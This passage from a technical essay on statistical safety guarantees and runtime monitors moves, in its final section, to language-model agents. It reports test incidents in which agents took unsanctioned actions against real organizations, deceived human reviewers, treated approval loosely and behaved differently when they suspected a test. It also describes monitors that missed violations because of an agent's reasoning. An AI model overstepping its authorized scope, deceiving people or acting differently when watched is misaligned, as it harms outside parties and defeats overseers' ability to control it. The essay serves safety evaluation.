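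They compared this method with single-value estimates and with UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm that builds sets of plausible models, and capped the memory of all three. Only the updating intervals led to the best policy both before and after the swap, and lower caps made the recovery faster. UCRL2 was slow even when the chain didn't change. It needed about 100,000 trajectories to recover from early bad estimates, compared with about 100 for the updating intervals. The agent also had to explore at random, giving a fifth of the probability to actions other than the most promising one, because otherwise it may never retry an action that used to be bad.

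### The guarantee that a switch removes

Suilen and colleagues left PAC intervals out of this experiment because the intervals' guarantee requires independent samples from a fixed distribution. If the agent tries the first action 10,000 times before the swap and 10,000 times after it, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 99% interval of about 0.49 to 0.51, although the true probability was 0.95 and is now 0.05.

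The updating intervals have no such guarantee even in a fixed environment. Their width shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. With the published starting values, 10,000 attempts leave an interval at most 0.001 wide, while the observed frequency has a standard error of 0.002. The interval therefore contains the true probability in fewer than one experiment in five. What Suilen and colleagues can promise is convergence to the true probability as the data grow without limit. In their experiments, the calculated worst case was usually, but not always, below the policy's true performance. (Their formula for the PAC version also contains an error. It divides the interval's half-width by the number of transitions, when it should divide the error rate.)

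An engineer can keep a valid confidence interval during gradual change if she knows how fast the satisfaction probability can change. Suppose it changes by at most 0.00001 between visits and she uses only the latest 3,000 visits. Hoeffding's inequality allows independent visits to have different probabilities, and it bounds their average to within 0.030 at 99% confidence. The current probability differs from that average by at most 0.015, so the total error is at most 0.045. A longer window would not reduce this bound, because the added drift would outweigh the reduction in sampling error. A sudden switch would violate the assumed limit on change between visits.

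### An error budget for twenty versions

Suppose the environment stays the same but the engineer releases twenty versions of the toy robot's policy, each certified at 95% confidence with fresh runs. Each certificate is sound on its own. The union bound on the probability that at least one is wrong is the sum of their error rates, 20 × 5% = 100%, which guarantees nothing. Because each version had fresh runs, the confidence levels can be multiplied instead, but this gives only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% confidence that all twenty certificates are correct.

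To cover any number of versions at a total error rate δ, she can give version k the error rate

δ_k = 6δ / (π²k²).

These rates add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The table shows how many failure-free runs she needs to certify a 99% satisfaction probability when δ = 0.05.

| Version | Error rate | Failure-free runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0304 | 348 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 668 |
| 20 | 0.000076 | 944 |
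| 100 | 0.000003 | 1,265 |

Certifying a single version at 95% confidence would take 299 runs. Under the series, the number of runs needed grows only slowly from version to version. If she knows there will be exactly twenty versions, she can give each an error rate of 0.0025 and use 597 runs per version, for a total of about 11,900 runs, compared with about 15,400 under the series.

The count k must include every certification attempt, even for versions she never releases. Suppose she tests twenty candidates that each succeed in 98.9% of runs, so none should be certified. Each has a 3.7% chance of 299 clean runs, so the chance that at least one passes is 53%. If she releases the one that passed and reports only its test, her claim of 95% confidence is false.

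Choosing and certifying a version on the same runs causes the same problem. The binomial calculation assumes that she fixed the policy before drawing the runs. If training could use the test runs, a policy might memorize good commands for those 299 starting positions and fail from all others. She can avoid this by choosing the version on one set of runs and certifying it on another.

Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, separate training data from test data. If a candidate policy fails the safety test, however, their program trains it further and tests it again on the same data. Their proof divides δ among the safety requirements but not among these attempts.

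### When an old certificate covers a new policy

Berducci and Grosu evaluate a new policy without running it, using recorded runs of the old one. They weight each run's safety cost by the probability that the new policy would take the recorded actions, divided by the probability under the old policy. This technique, importance sampling, works poorly over long runs. If the new policy is 1% more likely than the old one to take each of 200 recorded actions, the run's weight is 1.01²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3, so a few runs can dominate the average.

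The problem is worse when no recorded run violated a requirement, because every weighted cost is then zero, whatever the new policy does. The standard deviation is also zero, so the t-test used by Berducci and Grosu gives an upper bound of zero and any candidate passes. The Wald interval fails on such records for the same reason. Berducci and Grosu's experiments started from a random policy, whose runs presumably contained many failures. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, their method kept reducing the safety cost at a learning rate that made the cost swing widely under ordinary training.

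The coupling bound covers policies that are very close to each other. Here η is the largest probability, in any state, that their commands differ. For the toy robot's guarantee over 200 steps to fall from 0.997 to no lower than 0.99, η can be at most 0.000035, or about one different command in 28,000.

Stored runs often provide a better bound. Suppose each policy is deterministic, so it always issues the same command in a given state. The engineer computes the new policy's command for every state in the old policy's 1,000 clean runs. If the commands match throughout a run, the new policy would have produced the same run. If they match in 990 runs, she counts the other ten as failures and obtains a lower bound of 0.983 at 95% confidence. She can do this with logs from the real robot and so certify the new version for the real environment before it first runs there. The new version must not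 depend on those logs, for the reason given above, and the environment must not have changed since the robot recorded them.

If the commands differ, people near the robot may also react differently. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, study a car that plans around a pedestrian. The car keeps clear of every position within a radius r of the pedestrian's predicted path. After each policy update, they run the new policy several times and use conformal prediction to find a radius q that contained the pedestrian with high probability. Before the next update, they enlarge the radius to allow for the pedestrian's reaction:

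new radius = q + β × (largest change in any command).

The constant β limits how far a change in the car's commands can shift the pedestrian's path. For example, if q is 1.2 metres, β is 2 and no command changes by more than 0.1, the new radius is 1.4 metres. A larger radius changes the plan, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive conditions under which the radius and the policy converge.

The guarantee applies to every policy in the sequence, not just the final one. But each calibration has its own chance of error, so an engineer who wants all the radii to be valid at once still needs an error budget. She also needs a useful value of β, and none exists if a tiny change in the commands can have a large effect, as when a pedestrian jumps back as soon as the car exceeds a certain speed.

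### Bounds that stay valid however often one looks

The Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the engineer chose the number of runs in advance. If she checks the bound after every run and stops when it looks good, the error rate can exceed 5%. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … that allows such checks. It satisfies

P(p lies in C_n for every n) ≥ 1 − δ,

whereas an ordinary interval satisfies only P(p lies in C_n) ≥ 1 − δ for each n chosen in advance.

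Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, study intervals that contain the observed frequency and shrink at the usual rate of 1/√n. They show that, at small enough error rates, these intervals are certain to eventually exclude the true probability for some value of that probability. Most earlier algorithms for learning MDPs, including the one by Suilen and colleagues, recompute such intervals at full confidence until the result is precise enough, so their correctness proofs fail. Kueffner and colleagues found no implementation based on Hoeffding's inequality that reliably gave wrong answers, because that inequality is so cautious.

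One remedy is to divide the error allowance among the checks, using the same series as for policy versions. Another resembles SureSim's betting method and tests every candidate value q of the satisfaction probability. Before each run, the algorithm uses the earlier runs to predict the chance of success. After the run, it divides the probability it gave to the actual outcome by the probability of that outcome under q, then multiplies the ratios from all runs so far. It discards q as soon as the product reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever discards the true value is at most 5%.

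For a clean record, the predictions can be 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which multiply to 1/(n + 1). The lower bound q then solves

1 / ((n + 1) qⁿ) = 20.

After 1,000 clean runs, q is 0.990, compared with 0.997 if the engineer had fixed the number of runs in advance. Certifying 99% takes 984 clean runs instead of 299. A test designed for that one threshold needs fewer runs than 984. If she keeps a running product, multiplying it by 0.998/0.99 for each success and by 0.002/0.01 for each failure, it reaches 20 after 373 clean runs.

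For an MDP, Kueffner and colleagues divide the error allowance among all state-action pairs and run a confidence sequence for each. Their best method tests the expected value of the next state directly instead of estimating each transition probability. They report that their implementation needs 50 times fewer samples on average than the method of Ashok and colleagues when they use whichever method did best on each model, and about 38 times fewer with their single best method. Part of this gain came from better use of the error allowance, since the older scheme with Clopper-Pearson intervals and the 1/k² series needed only about 4.5 times as many samples as the best method.

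These guarantees assume that the transition probabilities never change. Kueffner and colleagues leave changing probabilities to future work.

### A monitor for the failure rate

The same kind of product can warn the engineer that a certificate no longer holds. Suppose the certificate allows a failure rate of 1% and she wants to notice if the rate has risen to 5%. The monitor starts at 1. After each run, it multiplies its value by the likelihood ratio of the two rates:

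- 0.05/0.01 = 5 after a failure
- 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96 after a success

It raises an alarm when the product reaches 20. This happens at the third failure if that failure comes within the first 47 runs, or at the fourth if it comes within the first 87.

If the true rate is 5%, the logarithm of the product grows on average by

0.05 ln 5 + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.99) = 0.0413

per run. Since ln 20 is 3.00, the delay is about 73 runs on average by simple division. The actual average is about 87, because the product only rises at a failure and usually jumps past 20. By then the robot has failed four or five times, so this monitor suits tasks in which a few failures are tolerable.

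If each run has at most a 1% chance of failure, whatever happened before it, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. An average failure rate of 1% is not enough to guarantee this bound. For example, if one day in ten is rainy, and the robot fails in 10% of runs on rainy days and never otherwise, its average failure rate is 1%, but the failures cluster and cause more false alarms.

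Even without an alarm, the rate may no longer be 1%. At rates below about 2.5%, the product tends to shrink, so a rise from 1% to 2% would probably go unnoticed. Kueffner and colleagues' test would eventually detect the rise because its predictions adapt to the observed rate.

A long period of good behaviour can also delay detection. After 1,000 runs at a 1% failure rate, the product is typically around 10⁻¹¹. If the rate then rises to 5%, the monitor needs nearly 700 more runs to raise an alarm. The engineer can shorten this delay by resetting the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1. A false alarm is then certain eventually, and the threshold only limits how often false alarms occur. With a threshold of 10,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 10,000 runs, and detecting a 5% rate takes somewhat more than 200 runs. Alternatively, the engineer can start an additional monitor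 each week and give the k-th one the error rate δ_k. The probability that any of them ever raises a false alarm stays below 5%, but the twentieth monitor needs a threshold of about 13,200 and takes about 240 runs to detect a 5% rate.

None of these monitors can account for failures that nobody records. If the robot fails in 5% of runs but the log contains only one failure in five, the recorded rate is 1% and the record looks just like that of a robot that meets its certificate. Even if the log contains half of the failures, the product barely tends to grow. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts failures from a robot policy's internal features and keeps learning from outcomes after deployment. The paper explicitly assumes that every reported outcome is correct. It also notes that simulation can make such monitors look better than they are, because every failed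 run lasted until the time limit. On one benchmark, a monitor that only measured elapsed time would catch every failure with about 10% false alarms. The evaluation therefore uses risk scores only up to the length of the shortest recorded run.

### Monitors that do not wait for a failure

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test a certificate during a run. Their certificate B is similar to *VeRecycle*'s C, but it is at least 1 at unsafe states and only has to avoid rising on average. The monitor keeps a running product. It chooses λ before each step, then multiplies the product by 1 + λ × (change in B) after the step. If the certificate is valid, the probability that the product reaches 1/α during a run is at most α.

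Suppose B rises by 0.02 at every step and λ is 10. Each step multiplies the product by 1.2, so with α = 0.05 the alarm comes after 17 steps, when B has risen by 0.34. If B started at 0.1, the robot is still in the safe region. With λ = 3, the alarm would take 52 steps and come too late. But if λ is too large, a sharp fall in B would make the product negative. The alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer describes the system, but it does not imply that this run will fail. Cao and colleagues tested the monitors together with a prepared intervention on a learned robot policy, and the combination reduced the number of unsafe runs.

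*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check the model that a certificate relies on. A monitor uses the model to predict each next state, compares the prediction with what happens, and maintains a high-probability interval for how well the model predicts the system. This can reveal a mismatch between the model and the system before it causes a failure. The paper also describes a weighted version that an engineer can adapt to a particular task.

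### Guarantees per run and long-run averages

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no assumption about how the environment changes. Ordinary conformal prediction sets its cutoff for a fixed error rate α, such as 5%. The adaptive version changes the rate after each run:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the bound was wrong in run t and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. An error lowers α_t, which makes the next bound more cautious. Adding up these changes over T runs shows that the share of wrong bounds differs from α by at most about 1/(γT). With γ = 0.01, this is about 10 percentage points after 1,000 runs and 1 point after 10,000.

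We can infer little about any particular run from the average. For example, a method meets its 5% target exactly if its bounds are right in 950 summer runs and wrong in the next 50 autumn runs. This can happen with γ = 0.01, because the 950 correct bounds raise α_t to about 0.5, and it takes more than 50 errors to bring it back to zero. When α_t is below zero, the method uses an infinite cutoff, which is always right but gives no information. Cao et al. and Mirzaeedodangeh et al. both give the lack of a stronger guarantee as a reason for not using adaptive methods.

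| Method | What it limits | Scope of the guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust conformal monitor (Zhao and colleagues) | Wrong bounds | Each new run, averaged over calibration sets | The shift stays within a chosen limit |
| Policy updates near people (Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues) | Pedestrian outside the radius | Each run, if the calibration succeeded | Known limit on people's reactions |
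| Certificate monitor (Cao and colleagues) | False alarms | Each run, at any step | The monitor observes the state |
| Likelihood-ratio monitor | False alarms | The monitor's whole lifetime | Outcomes recorded correctly |
| Monitor with resets | Frequency of false alarms | Long-run average | Outcomes recorded correctly |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | Wrong bounds | Long-run average | The true outcome is known after each run |

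A limit of 5% per run still allows about five false alarms in a hundred runs, so a robot that works all day needs a smaller α or a limit on total false alarms across runs. Real data can also violate the conditions these limits depend on. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) used real forecasting data to test change detectors designed to limit the frequency of false alarms. The detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends publishing the number of alarms on data without a change alongside any theoretical guarantee.

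In the same study, the automatic response to the alarms caused the damage, and the measured benefit came from a component with no guarantee. An engineer who stops a robot or returns to an older policy after every alarm therefore has to limit the harm this does when the alarm is false, because none of these guarantees limits it.

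## Language-model agents tested in simulated and in live networks

A language-model agent is a language model that issues commands to a computer, reads the results and chooses the next command, sometimes thousands of times in one run. It usually has permission to use some systems and not others. The requirement that it never acts outside this authorized scope is a temporal property, like the toy robot's duty to stay out of the forbidden zone:

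φ = G[0,T] (the action is within the authorized scope).

Measuring a distance is enough to tell whether the robot has entered the zone, but someone has to judge each of an agent's actions, and the scope itself may be unclear. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran agents that were allowed to attack certain simulated networks. The agents also had internet access so that they could download tools but, according to OpenAI, nobody told them explicitly how they could use it. AISI intended the boundary to be the edge of the simulated network. Read literally, that boundary would make every download a violation, so the number of violations depends on which outside actions the judge allows.

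### Attacks inside a simulation

In September 2026 AISI published results from its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters that block offensive hacking, were off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others install) in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. These rates count only completed attacks, so the models may have violated φ more often.

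Both percentages are consistent with 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol, though larger numbers of runs and attacks also fit. With 48 runs each, the 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals would be 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol. GPT-5.5's zero comes from a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. If that set had 20 runs, for example, seeing no attacks would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence.

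AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It also often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. To count violations, an engineer has to decide whether that reply changed the scope.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the opposite ranking from OpenAI's own tests, describing Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Both results can be correct, since everyday coding tasks and AISI's hacking scenarios come from different distributions. A company that wants to deploy Astra for a third kind of work can't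 tell from either result which model would violate φ less often in that work.

### Ten of 122 runs on the live internet

In the July runs, the simulated network was connected to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people to win approval, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organization disclosed similar cases on the same day.

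AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The resulting counts are below, with intervals that we calculated.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (20.9%) | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (2.9%) | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 10 of 122 (8.2%) | 4.0% to 14.6% |

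The pooled interval contains neither Mythos 5's observed rate nor Sol's. The Clopper-Pearson calculation assumes that every run has the same probability of violation, but the pooled runs came from seven models. If the runs were independent, the interval would still cover the average probability for this mix of models, because unequal probabilities only make the total number of violations less variable. Nobody deploys this mix, however, and at Mythos 5's observed rate, 122 runs would have produced about 26 violations instead of 10.

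The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and reused. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity. In the extreme case, one Mythos 5 run could have prompted the violations in the other eight. Mythos 5 would then have one spontaneous violation in 35 runs, the same as Sol, and even its separate interval would be wrong.

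The tasks also varied. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within scope. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks encourage agents to go out of scope, but some agents did so even with the correct instructions. Estimating the violation rate in deployment would require the rate for each kind of task and how often each kind occurs in real use.

Sol was tested in both simulated and live networks, but its results provide little evidence about the effect of simulation. Its simulated rate of 6.3% lies well within the interval from its live runs, and the simulated and live tasks were different. Paired trials, like those used to correct a robot's success rate, would make the comparison fair, but each live trial could harm people outside the test.

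### The same model in different tests

Anthropic (2026) built simulated versions of the summer's incidents to test its own models. An automated auditor set up the scenarios and tried to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5's rate of misconduct depended heavily on the scenario.

| Test of Mythos 5 | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| AISI's live-internet runs | 21% |
| Simulated hacking task with no solution inside the scope | 82% |
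| Simulated coding task that requires leaving a closed environment | 59% |
| Simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out | 0% |

The 82% comes from 150 runs, so the sampling error is small. Anthropic still advises caution with such rates because it doesn't know how often impossible tasks or ambiguous authorizations occur in deployment.

The violation rate depends on what counts as a violation as much as on the scenario. AISI also measured how often models broke the rules of its hacking exercises, for instance by using prohibited shortcuts. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs. That is 14%, with an interval of about 11% to 18%. GPT-5.5 completed no supply-chain attacks in the September tests, but it broke the rules of the hacking exercises in 11.4% of its runs.

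### Recognizing the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test can have a very different violation rate in deployment, even on the same task. Let w be the probability that the agent takes its environment for a test, and let a and b be its violation rates when it does and when it doesn't. Then

P(violation) = w·a + (1 − w)·b.

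Suppose an agent believes it is being tested in half of its test runs, and that it violates φ 60% of the time when it believes this and never otherwise. Its measured violation rate is 30%. If it mistakes 1% of real tasks for tests, its violation rate in deployment is 0.6%, and if it mistakes 90% of them, the rate is 54%. More test runs would make the 30% estimate more precise but would not show how often the agent mistakes real tasks for tests.

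An agent's awareness of being tested can raise or lower its measured rate of misbehaviour. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, also gives causal evidence that awareness of being tested reduces covert behaviour, so part of the improvement might disappear in deployment.

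Anthropic found the opposite pattern in its simulated hacking task, where two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, but only after stating that their environment was a simulation. They were right, so they might take such actions far less often on real tasks. However, in an earlier test, Mythos 5 called the real internet a simulation for hours.

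AISI has tried to make its tests harder to recognize. In its simulation of a coding agent inside an AI company, models consider that they might be in a test much less often than in Petri, the public tool on which the simulation builds. AISI also summarized its staff's real coding tasks and ran them in the simulation, to separate suspicion about the task from suspicion about the environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) reports that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish the resulting records from real deployment data.

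This is encouraging, but as with the toy robot's real and simulated runs, a difference that matters can be hard to notice. Suppose a revealing detail appears in 5% of test runs and never in deployment, and the runs are otherwise identical. Even a perfect guesser who sees one record would correctly identify whether it came from a test or deployment only 52.5% of the time, and distinguishing this from coin tossing would take about 1,500 guesses. Yet an agent that behaves well only when it sees the detail could have a violation rate up to five percentage points higher in deployment, which is too much if the requirement is at most 1%.

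Models' written reasoning is an imperfect measure of their awareness. OpenAI measures "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, only when the model writes it down. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, so a lower recorded rate could mean less metagaming or just less writing about it. OpenAI's system card states that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

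### One line that changes the behaviour

An agent's probability of satisfying φ can be 1 in one environment and 0 in another, even if the environments' outputs differ by only one line. This can happen when that line reveals that the agent is being tested and the agent follows a different plan after reading it.

The coupling bound gives no guarantee in this case, because the revealing line always appears in one environment and never in the other, which makes the mismatch at that step η = 1.

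Bounds that rely on the closeness of inputs fail because they assume that a small change in the input causes a small change in behaviour. Suppose an engineer measures the distance between two environments by the share of lines that differ, and changing one line in 1,000 raises the probability of violation from 0 to 1. The distance is 0.001, so the Lipschitz constant must be at least 1,000. At that distance, the resulting bound on the change in probability is at least 1, so it rules nothing out. A smaller constant would make the bound false.

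In experiments with Mythos 5, Anthropic replayed a recorded run from the point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan. Adding technical signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share with actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Anthropic then added one line stating outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet. The model never continued on its original route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. Neither the size of an edit nor its effect on the model's stated beliefs would have predicted its effect on behaviour.

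Removing every revealing detail from a test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and inferred who was operating it.

### A simulator connected to the world

Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026, that its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations in three incidents, and it later found a fourth. All four occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, whereas Anthropic believed that these tests were isolated.

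The supposed simulator therefore included part of the real world, and violations that the testers expected to be harmless could affect real people. In one incident, software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new software.

The models misread the situation in different ways. Mythos 5 repeatedly called its environment a simulation. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but the reasoning in the original run clearly did so for only about 1%. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise authorized the attack. In replays, evidence that the company was real hardly affected its behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays with any action against the company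 from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. A test that measured only evaluation awareness would have missed the relevant cause for Opus 4.7, its assumption that the attack was authorized.

Anthropic first attributed the incidents to the models' belief that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation as too strong, because the only evidence for it was what the models had written. The company now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

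A search of about 141,000 transcripts found the six runs involved in the first three incidents, a rate of about one in 23,500. In the simulated hacking task, violations occurred in 82% of Mythos 5's runs. The two figures cover different models and tasks, so neither can be used to correct the other. Any rate based on recorded violations also depends on such searches, and this one missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

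A configuration error can also affect a test that is isolated from the internet. In AISI's later "Zero Energy" simulation of a hardened company network, GPT-6.2 Astra gained control in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes give a Clopper-Pearson lower bound of 78% on its success rate, at 95% confidence. But an error let the models reach internal systems from the start, so the bound applies to an easier starting position than AISI intended. The simulated company also had no security team to respond and no real users (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

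### Temporal guarantees for agents

*Pro2Guard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) applies probabilistic model checking to language-model agents. It converts recorded runs into sequences of symbolic states and estimates a Markov chain from them, with PAC bounds on the estimates. During a new run, it calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if that probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Wang and colleagues tested the method on household agents and autonomous vehicles.

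Such a guarantee requires that new runs follow the same distribution as the recorded ones and that the symbolic state contain everything that affects the agent's next action. The second condition is hard to meet for an agent that reads its whole history. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the authorized scope into replays of Mythos 5's run. When the reminder came immediately before the next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. With one, two and three turns in between, it stopped in 55%, 45% and 40%. A Markov chain with a single state for "has received the reminder" would give all four cases the same probability of stopping. Adding a counter for the turns since the reminder would fix this example, but the engineer would have to know that the delay matters.

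Replaying old runs with a new model does not give a general guarantee either. Opus 5 refused to continue in every replay from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but Opus 5 almost always continued from a similar point in the run of an unreleased Anthropic model.

A monitor can stop an agent before it violates φ, but the agent's false belief that its environment is simulated can mislead the monitor too. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning described the environment as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. An engineer therefore can't estimate the rate of undetected violations by multiplying the agent's violation rate by the monitor's average miss rate, since the monitor may miss most often when the agent is wrong.

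Restricting the network removes the need to predict the agent's behaviour. If a barrier blocks every connection outside the authorized systems, the agent cannot act on any other system, whatever it believes. If the barrier fails in a fraction κ of runs, at most a fraction κ can include an action on an outside system. This bound needs no assumption about evaluation awareness, but it doesn't cover misuse of the systems inside the barrier. Nor can κ be estimated by treating runs as independent, because one configuration error can disable the barrier in every run of an exercise. Before starting the agent, engineers can check for such errors by testing from inside the network whether any outside address responds.
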